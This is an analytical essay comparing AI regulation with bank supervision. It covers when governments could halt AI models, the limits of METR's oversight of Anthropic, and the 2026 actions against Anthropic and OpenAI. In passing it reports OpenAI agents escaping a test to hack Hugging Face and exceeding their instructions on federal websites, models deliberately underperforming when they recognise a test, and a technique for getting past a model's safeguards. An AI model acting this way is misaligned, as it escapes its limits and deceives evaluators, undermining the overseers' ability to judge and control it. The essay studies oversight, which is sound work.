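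Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that US federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their guidance in 2026, while state attorneys general urged Congress to do the opposite.

Under DORA, European supervisors can inspect a critical supplier, make recommendations and in some cases impose penalties, mainly to reduce the risk that the supplier fails or suffers an outage. Their inspections could also make a halt safer by showing which banks rely on which model and whether those banks have tested a replacement. But officially calling a developer critical to the banking system could discourage a halt, because anyone who ordered one would have to explain why it was worth the risk.

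Marc Andries, who helps direct the EU's oversight under DORA, said AI companies had expressed interest in joining the scheme. Being supervised might help them sell to cautious banks, and might also add to the impression that they are indispensable.

### Three kinds of halt

The harm depends heavily on what the government stops. It could order a developer to withdraw one model, stop training new ones, or stop all operations. The ranking below is an inference from the channels described above, assuming each halt applies to one developer and lasts several months.

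| What the government halts | Who loses service immediately | Likely effect on suppliers and investors | Harm spread to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Users of that model | Small, if customers accept another model | Least |
| New training | Nobody | Larger, because future sales depend on new models | Moderate |
| The whole company | All its customers | Largest, because revenue stops and suppliers may go unpaid | Most |

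Withdrawing one model usually does the least harm because many customers can fall back on an older model from the same developer, which already works with their software. The shutdown of two Anthropic models in June 2026 was of this kind. The harm would be greater if the withdrawn model were the only one good enough for important work.

A halt on new training leaves existing services running, so for the first few weeks it would disturb customers less than withdrawing a model. Over several months, investors might decide that the developer was falling behind, and suppliers might lose orders for chips and data centers. Stopping new training at every leading developer could do more financial damage than closing one company, because rivals would not replace the lost orders with their own.

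Closing a whole company causes both kinds of harm. Officials who dealt with HSBC feared the consequences of revoking its license, which a lesser penalty might have avoided. Similarly, a government that could only shut down an entire AI developer would have more reason to wait than one that could withdraw a single model.

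## Would an AI regulator know when to act, and what would waiting cost?

Even if a government could withdraw a single AI model with little disruption to anyone else, it would have to decide whether the model was dangerous enough to withdraw. Bank supervisors have audited accounts and capital ratios to guide similar decisions, and they have often delayed anyway. An AI regulator would have less evidence, and most of it would come from the developer.

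### What each regulator can see

| | Bank supervisor | AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Current condition | Audited accounts | Scores on capability tests, many of them run by the developer |
| Known faults | Examiners' findings, based on the bank's own files | Incident reports and the developer's risk reports |
| Warning line | A capital ratio set by law | Often a threshold that the developer sets for itself |
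| Outside opinion | Auditors, investors and uninsured lenders | Evaluators who work on terms the developer accepts |

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI*, list what the US Food and Drug Administration can observe before it approves a drug. The product is an identifiable molecule, and the agency sees trial results on roughly the same schedule as the company. It also knows where to look for harm. For example, many drugs strain the liver, and doctors have standard ways to measure the damage. Carpenter and Ezell think leading AI models fit this system poorly, partly because it is hard to define the product and to estimate the probability of harms that nobody has seen yet.

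An AI regulator may also learn about a model late. Developers use new models in their own research before releasing them, and some are never released. Mehta notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test the most capable general-purpose models and report serious incidents, but that tools meant only for internal use remain largely outside any formal rules.

Test scores have weaknesses of their own. Once a model gets nearly everything right, its score can no longer show much improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found this happening increasingly with the tests Anthropic uses. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Models may also recognize a test and behave differently, whereas a bad loan stays bad when an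 examiner looks at it. Mehta cites experiments in which some models that recognized a test deliberately did badly.

Incidents are harder to dispute than test scores, but they come only after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In September, the chair of a British parliamentary committee was still asking the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

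A bank's financial accounts can also mislead. Washington Mutual and Silicon Valley Bank were both officially well capitalized until they failed. But examiners could read the banks' internal files and had found serious faults, so the supervisors' main problem was acting on what they knew. An AI regulator might not find such faults in the first place.

### What METR saw at Anthropic

Checks before a release rely heavily on the developer. METR's September 1 assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks (standard test sets), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few of its own tests during ten business days of access. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

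Another METR project, which ran from mid-August to late October, went much further. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, holding about fifteen interviews and studying internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Faster research is a warning sign rather than a danger in itself, because if each model helps to build the next, dangerous abilities could appear before anyone has prepared for them.

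METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index of many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR thought most of them fit about equally well. A regulator could conclude from this range that progress had barely accelerated or that its pace had nearly tripled.

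In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, a much higher number. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this is compatible with METR's estimate. Better models come from both more computing power and better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better methods takes labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers must work four to nine times as fast (the square of two to three). Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first. The calculation depends on simple assumptions, but it shows why a regulator would need to know what a figure measures before reacting to it.

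The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached a conclusion on it.

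Anthropic let METR publish a conclusion more alarming than Anthropic's own earlier statements, so the redactions do not prove that it was hiding bad news. Full publication would not have settled the matter either, because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's researchers were also uncertain about it.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it depends on the company for access and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticized redactions. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague review that person's work. Kane's worry about bank supervisors who hope for jobs in the industry could also apply to AI evaluators.

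Legislators could not get the missing evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full version in late November. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

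Governments have powers that an invited evaluator lacks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, supports a proposal for Congress to subpoena Anthropic. METR's experience therefore indicates what voluntary oversight can achieve, and a regulator with a legal right to inspect could see more. Developers have also sometimes been more open, as when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

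### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

Anthropic's public report in August 2026 described the speedup from AI as significant but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in a private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

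METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

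The uncertainty is so large that the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close to the threshold the company might be. At IndyMac, by contrast, the supervisor let the bank change the figure. A bank cannot rewrite its own capital requirement, however, whereas Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the company's policy changes. The update may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic set the threshold, measured its own progress toward it and decided how much of the result to publish.

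A weak safety report does not always mean that a model is dangerous. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. Among other problems, the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed with the conclusion because later tests had suggested that the model could not automate research. A regulator that halted models whenever their developers' arguments were weak would have halted this one, even though METR agreed that the risk was very low.

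### Four things that AI lacks

Mehta concedes four differences between banking and AI. One is that banking has an accounting identity. A bank's assets always equal its debts plus its capital, so if an auditor finds that $10 of loans are worthless, $10 must come out of capital. AI capabilities have no such equation. If a model turns out to be better at hacking than its developer thought, no other figure has to change, so an auditor cannot find the mistake by checking whether the totals agree.

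A second difference is that nobody continuously prices the risk an AI model poses to outsiders. When a bank looks weaker, uninsured lenders charge it more or stop lending. They can be wrong, but their actions give a supervisor a signal that the bank does not control. Investors in an AI developer mostly care about losses to the company, so a model that endangered outsiders while earning high profits could raise the company's value.

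AI also moves faster than banking. Mehta puts its cycles at weeks to quarters, while credit booms and busts take years. Supervisors spent more than seven months on an agreement with Silicon Valley Bank and never finished it. If METR is right about Anthropic's pace, the company would now make roughly as much progress in seven months as it previously did in fourteen.

Finally, AI has no lender of last resort. A central bank can lend sound banks the cash they need and so stop a run it failed to prevent. Mehta sees no equivalent for stopping a misaligned AI system (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) once it has spread. This difference matters most for the harm that waiting could do, because AI regulators would lack a remedy that has rescued bank supervisors from their own delays.

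### Would a spared developer gamble?

An insolvent bank gambles because its owners have nothing left to lose. The owners of a successful AI developer have a great deal to lose, which should make them more cautious, but they may still have other reasons to take risks that are bad for everyone else.

Limited liability, which caps shareholders' losses at what they have invested, can encourage risk-taking even at a healthy company. Suppose a developer worth $50 can release a model that earns $10 with 95 percent probability and otherwise causes $1,000 of harm. If the model causes that harm, the victims can recover only what the company has.

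| | No disaster (95%) | Disaster (5%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | +$10 | −$50 | +$7 |
| Everyone else | $0 | −$950 | −$47.50 |
| Total | +$10 | −$1,000 | −$40.50 |

The owners gain by releasing the model, although society loses far more on average. A company worth $1,000 would refuse, because its owners would lose $40.50 on average. The incentive to release therefore depends on how large the possible harm is compared with the company's value. A developer that was running out of money would have a stronger incentive and would most closely resemble an insolvent bank. OpenAI needs new investors, so it could end up in that position if investors lost confidence. This argument concerns only incentives, however, and researchers disagreed about how many savings and loans gambled even when they were insolvent.

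Competition is a separate reason a developer might not wait. If it expects a rival to release a similar model next month, it may see little point in waiting, even if it would have to pay for all the harm it caused. The companies' own behavior provides some evidence of this pressure. Anthropic withheld evidence about a risk it considers serious because rivals might benefit from it, and Byrne complained that this put competition ahead of public safety. White also points out in the letter that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to "pace the frontier." Anthropic would have less need to ask this of its rivals if it could slow down without losing ground to them. Mehta adds that in 2026 Anthropic replaced earlier commitments to pause development with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

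This is stronger evidence that competition affects what Anthropic discloses and promises than that it led the company to release a dangerous model, which remains unproven. Commercial secrecy is also normal in most industries, although few companies say their secrets concern a serious public risk.

A developer might also take more risk because it expects the government to spare it. Weak banks do something similar in Martynova and colleagues' model when they refuse to raise capital. Mehta expects a related problem in AI, where developers might hide progress or rush to pass a milestone before stricter controls begin. Researchers could test both predictions by checking whether developers shortened their safety tests after a government spared one developer, and whether companies facing the same competition but a stricter government behaved differently.

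Competition has the most direct support of the three explanations, and it calls for a different remedy. Making owners put more of their own money at risk would weaken the incentive to take risks that limited liability creates, but it would not stop developers from racing. Halting one developer could make its rivals race harder if they expected to win its customers.

### A worked example of waiting

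Delay can be expensive even if the developer takes no new risks. Suppose a halt costs society $10 and would certainly prevent a $100 harm. If the harm has a 5 percent chance, its expected cost is $5, so it is better to leave the model in use. At 10 percent the two costs are equal, and above that the public should want a halt.

A regulator may weigh the costs differently from the public. Customers and investors would complain about a halt immediately, while the harm might come later, under a different regulator. Suppose a halt costs $10 in total and the harm would cost $100, but the regulator bears 80 percent of the halt's cost and only 20 percent of the harm's. The regulator's share is then $8 for the halt and $20 for the harm, so it waits until the probability of harm reaches 8/20, or 40 percent. The public would want a halt once the probability passed 10 percent, but wouldn't get one until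 it reached 40 percent.

Now suppose that more customers come to depend on the model, raising the cost of a halt by 10 percent every quarter.

| | Now | After 4 quarters | After 8 quarters | After 10 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a halt | $10.00 | $14.64 | $21.44 | $25.94 |
| Danger at which the public should want a halt | 10% | 15% | 21% | 26% |
| Danger at which the regulator acts | 40% | 59% | 86% | Never |

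After ten quarters, the regulator would not order a halt even if the harm were certain, because its share of the halt's cost would exceed $20.

Consider a model with a 30 percent chance of causing the harm. Halting it now costs $10 and avoids an expected loss of $30, so the public gains $20. Waiting eight quarters cuts that gain by more than half, to $8.56, even if nothing goes wrong in the meantime.

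The public's own threshold for halting a model also rises as people come to rely on it, because a halt then hurts more of them. A regulator who has waited two years can therefore truthfully say that a halt has become harder to justify. This makes the delay hard to criticize at any given moment, even though the regulator could have avoided much of the problem by acting earlier.

### What the example leaves out

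The figures are invented, and the example assumes that the regulator knows the probability of harm. A real regulator would have to estimate it from imperfect tests. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models will cause the harm unless someone halts them, and a test flags 80 percent of these dangerous models and 10 percent of the safe ones. The test will flag 40 dangerous models and 95 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30 percent chance of being dangerous.

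At the original cost of $10, the public should want all 135 halted, even though 95 of the halts would be false alarms. A regulator with a 40 percent threshold would halt none. A regulator who acted in the public's interest would look wrong about seven times out of ten, and each developer with a safe model could complain that the halt had cost it money for nothing.

The example also leaves out what a regulator can learn by waiting. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, and a one-month test will show whether it is. If the model is dangerous, it has a 10 percent chance of doing its harm during that month. Pausing it for the month costs $1 of the $10 that a full halt would cost, and the regulator bears the same shares as before.

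| Choice | Average cost of halting | Average harm | Total cost to the public | Cost to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order a full halt now | $10.00 | $0 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Leave the model in use during the test | $1.80 | $2.00 | $3.80 | $1.84 |
| Pause the model during the test | $2.80 | $0 | $2.80 | $2.24 |

A full halt costs the most, even though the 20 percent chance of danger is twice the public's original threshold. Waiting for the test costs much less, and a pause costs even less. The regulator would still leave the model in use, because it would bear most of the cost of even a short pause, while others would bear most of the harm.

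An AI regulator can undo a pause more easily than a bank supervisor can undo a closure, because a bank is hard to reopen after a receiver has sold it. If the test finds no danger, the developer can put the model back into service. The pause may still do some lasting damage if customers have moved to a rival or investors have lost confidence, and a longer test would increase both risks.

Some harms cannot be reversed. The example assumes a $100 loss that somebody can eventually pay for, as a deposit insurer pays for a failed bank. If the harm included many deaths, $100 might be far too low. At $1,000, the public should want a halt once the probability of harm reached 1 percent, and even the reluctant regulator would act at 4 percent. But anyone could justify almost any halt by imagining a large enough disaster, so a regulator would need evidence for the size of the harm as well as its probability.

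## When did the US government halt AI models in 2026, and when did it not?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models three days after their release because of a flaw that Anthropic considered minor. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked another company, and OpenAI itself decided to pause. These decisions are the first real evidence of whether officials treat AI developers the way bank supervisors have treated large banks.

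### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive work. The government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release, a person close to the company said in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

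Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the concern to the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The warning was harder to dismiss because Amazon, though it competes with Anthropic, is also one of its main investors and stood to lose money if the warning hurt Anthropic.

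At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company would need a license to give any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer writes that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models running.

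The Commerce Department removed a major AI product in one evening, so officials can avoid delays like the one at Silicon Valley Bank if they are willing to skip the usual steps.

### The disputed evidence

In his letter, Lutnick warned that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, but he gave no facts to support this.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarizes a fuller account given publicly by David Sacks, by then the former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the flaw could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It said the technique had exposed a few minor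 software weaknesses that other public models could also find. Anthropic also denies that anyone genuinely asked for its cooperation, according to an article from CEPA, a foreign policy research center.

Later tests support Anthropic on the technical question. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same weaknesses. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the order harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic ran the tests and chose the expert, so neither is independent. But Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing center also examined Fable 5's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic had good reason to report this accurately, since the department could easily have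 contradicted it.

The government still had a reasonable argument for caution. Fable 5's safeguards restricted access to all the abilities of Mythos 5, so bypassing them could expose more powerful abilities than bypassing a weak model's safeguards would. Amazon's technique had not reached those abilities, but on June 12 officials could not rule out that a similar one would. This argument supports a short pause for testing better than it supports an indefinite ban.

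### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers the department relied on. A 2018 law lets it impose interim export controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation lets it require a license when it finds an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence agencies of certain countries. The department can impose this license requirement by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation.

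Neither power fitted the case well. Customers use Fable 5 over the internet, and the model never leaves Anthropic's computers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover it. The regulation also concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's order applied to every foreigner. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thought the government's theory plausible on its face but doubted that using a model remotely counts as an export.

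Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. Legion, a legal technology company and Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

### Who lost access, and who objected

Legion's employees in Canada lost access to Fable 5. Allied governments that had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems lost access to it too. By Sunday, June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. European politicians took the shutdown as a warning about relying on American technology. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a nation that relied on it could be "unplugged overnight."

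These complaints were about losing a service, not about losses spreading from one company to another. The order also came when withdrawing the model would cause unusually little disruption, because the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The order is therefore weak evidence about whether officials would withdraw a model that banks and hospitals had spent a year building into their systems.

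### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5 and reserved the right to change the list "at any time," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline.

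In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. It also promised the government early access to its most capable future models, quick reports of serious flaws, and staff and computing power for joint research. Ten days before the order, President Trump had invited developers to submit models for government testing and ruled out mandatory licensing. By the end of June, the government had obtained much of what a licensing system would provide, at least from Anthropic.

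Personal relations may also have helped end the dispute, though they had no bearing on how dangerous the model was. The Next Web (2026) reports that Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, took part in the talks with Lutnick, while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance to reduce friction.

### The Pentagon's designation

Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict since the winter. Defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened either to declare the company a supply-chain risk or to treat it as essential to national security and compel it to provide its services. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using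 Anthropic's technology, and in early March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

Anthropic could still offer Claude to the public, so this was not a halt in the sense used here. It came closer to a halt for defense contractors, whom Hegseth tried to bar from all business with the company. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, which is the reverse of the usual safety concern.

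The Pentagon did not stop using Claude immediately. On March 6, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on September 11 that the department was still moving its classified work to other models.

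If Claude was a serious risk, the Pentagon tolerated that risk in some of its most sensitive systems for more than six months because the model was hard to replace. A bank supervisor who keeps a failing bank open for lack of a buyer is in a similar position. But officials may never have thought Claude was very dangerous. Judge Rita Lin took that view when she struck down one of the two designations on August 27, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models, and the Pentagon had kept seeking a contract with Anthropic after declaring it a threat.

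The other designation still stands. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat a contractor's openly stated restrictions as a supply chain risk. Anthropic asked the court on October 13 to reconsider, according to Reuters' *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding* (2026). Morse predicted on November 20 that the full court would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

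By September the administration was openly divided over Anthropic. "We trust Anthropic," Lutnick said in an interview quoted in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), adding that the company had done what officials asked. A day after the interview appeared, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

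### OpenAI's incidents and pauses

The government also slowed OpenAI in June, but without an order. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. The company made the model widely available on July 9, after talks about its safeguards. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that the government still denied running an unofficial licensing system.

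Later in July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. One of the models involved was a version of GPT-5.6 that the public could already use. OpenAI paused the training of new models.

OpenAI paused training again on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Education reported no leak of private information and no damage. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards," which left the company to judge when it had done enough.

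The same week, Trump told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes." He cited rivalry with China: "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." He was talking about AI in general rather than OpenAI's latest incident, and he had just agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI's dangers.

It is unclear whether any authority considered ordering OpenAI to stop. Neither Kahn and Forlini's account of the July incident nor the AsiaOne article about September mentions such a proposal. But officials could have discussed an order privately, as officials did when they considered prosecuting HSBC in emails that did not become public for years.

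### Federal action after September

At least one federal agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in October, in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, that the FTC had demanded documents in an inquiry it began that summer. The documents reportedly concerned safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and people at other AI companies, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

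The FTC's inquiry concerns unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The agency could find that a company exaggerated a model's safety without deciding whether the model was too dangerous to use.

Trump's language softened in early November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*). The administration's main step that fall was a voluntary accord with AI companies in September, which did not give it the power to halt them.

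### Why did only Anthropic receive an order?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face hack the most severe event the company had seen. The hack harmed an outside business, whereas Anthropic knew of no harm from the flaw in Fable 5. If officials had responded only to the damage done, they would have had more reason to stop OpenAI than Anthropic.

| Episode in 2026 | What officials did | What the company did |
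|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limits military uses, February | Barred Claude from Pentagon systems | Refused to give way, then sued |
| Flaw in Fable 5, June | Required a license for foreign access | Withdrew both models and negotiated |
| GPT-5.6, June | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | Agreed |
| Hugging Face hack, July | No halt reported | Paused training |
| Conduct on federal websites, September | No halt reported | Paused training again |

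At most, a company's importance to the economy may explain why officials were willing to interfere with the release of a new model but not with training. Stopping training could have frightened the investors OpenAI needed, so its importance may have protected it, as size protected Citigroup. But officials still delayed GPT-5.6. Fable 5 was not spared either, although investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

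It is also debatable whether leaving OpenAI alone was forbearance. No federal rule set out when a regulator should halt a developer's training, so the accusation has to be judged on the facts of the case. The hack was a strong reason to act, but OpenAI's prompt pause made an order less urgent.

There is more direct evidence for political hostility toward Anthropic. Lin found that the Pentagon's designation was retaliation, Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. However, Lin's ruling concerned other officials and a different law, and the complaint about Fable 5 came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The Commerce Department also lifted its order in less than three weeks, which would be odd if officials mainly wanted to hurt the company. Hostility may better explain how suddenly and broadly they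 acted than why they acted.

Export controls, the available legal tool, also suited Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. They restrict who may receive a technology, and the worry about Fable 5 was that foreign attackers would use it. The danger at Hugging Face came from OpenAI's own agents during a test and involved no foreign customer. But this only partly excuses the lack of action against OpenAI, because Commerce officials had stretched the law in June and could have tried again. A similar letter barring OpenAI's foreign employees from its new models would have severely disrupted its research.

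The company's willingness to cooperate could explain most of the episodes. OpenAI limited a release when officials asked and paused training without an order. Anthropic reportedly refused to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and an order followed. Bank supervisors also tend to save formal orders for banks that ignore informal requests. This explanation depends on whether officials gave Anthropic a genuine chance to cooperate, which the company denies. Even if the explanation is right, OpenAI's pauses were not an adequate substitute for an order, because OpenAI could end them whenever it chose and pausing training does not withdraw models that customers already use.

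Trump cited China as his reason for refusing to slow AI, and did not say that OpenAI's pause had made an order unnecessary. In June, Lutnick had cited China as a reason to restrict Anthropic. The two positions are compatible if the aim is to keep building the best models while keeping them away from rivals. Officials with that aim would restrict foreign access but avoid interrupting training, which is roughly what they did. But the June order also cut off close allies and interrupted the work of American security teams, so it was a clumsy way to stay ahead of China.

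Five episodes at two companies under one administration are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic had angered the administration, had reportedly refused a request, and had a problem that export controls could plausibly cover. OpenAI differed on all three counts. A more informative case would be one in which a company on good terms with the White House refused to withdraw a dangerous model, or one in which an Anthropic model escaped from a test and the company paused voluntarily.

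The June order shows that a leading AI developer is not too important for a government to act against. None of the episodes shows whether officials would force an unwilling developer to stop training new models.

### Was the reversal forbearance?

Washington Mutual's supervisor dropped a requirement at the bank's request even though the fault remained. But Anthropic blocked the specific technique that had caused the concern before the Commerce Department lifted its order, so this looks more like a company satisfying a regulator than a regulator giving up.

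It also looks like the correction of an error. If what Fable 5 did was dangerous enough to justify a worldwide ban, the government should also have worried about GPT-5.5 and the other models that could do the same, but it left them on the market. Either the order against Anthropic was excessive, or leaving the other models alone was forbearance. The first is more likely, since so many security experts thought the order was a mistake.

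But customers, allies and investors would have objected to a justified halt too, putting the same pressure on the department to end it. The department did not explain exactly how Anthropic had resolved its concerns. Without a published standard for what counted as dangerous on June 12 and safe on June 30, outsiders cannot be certain whether officials corrected a mistake or gave in to pressure. The next official to consider a halt may remember only that the last one brought immediate complaints and lasted 19 days. As with Lehman's collapse, one bad experience could shape later decisions, and might make officials slower to act against a model that really is dangerous.

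## Can rules set in advance make a regulator act?

American bank supervisors have had a published standard for acting since 1991, unlike the officials who halted Anthropic's models. That year Congress, angry about the cost of the savings-and-loan crisis, set the capital levels below which supervisors must act and specified what they must do. This rule, called prompt corrective action, is the best-known attempt to use law to prevent regulatory forbearance.

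### How prompt corrective action works

The rule sorts banks into five categories by several capital ratios, and a bank's weakest ratio decides its category. The table shows the simplest ratio, which compares capital with total assets.

| Category | Capital as a share of assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized | 5% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalized | 4% to 5% | The bank needs the FDIC's permission to take brokered deposits |
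| Undercapitalized | Below 4% | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital, usually within 45 days, and faces limits on growth, acquisitions and new branches |
| Significantly undercapitalized | Below 3% | The supervisor must also take at least one further step, such as making the bank sell shares, merge or replace its managers |
| Critically undercapitalized | 2% or less, counting only tangible capital | The supervisor must normally close the bank within 90 days |

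Suppose a bank has $1,000 million of assets and $60 million of capital, or 6 percent. After losing $25 million, it has 3.6 percent and must submit a plan. Another $10 million of losses takes it to 2.6 percent, and the supervisor must impose a further sanction. A final $8 million takes it to 1.8 percent, and the 90 days begin. If the bank really does still have $17 million of capital, a receiver might be able to sell it at no cost to the insurer, and the owners have money at stake throughout.

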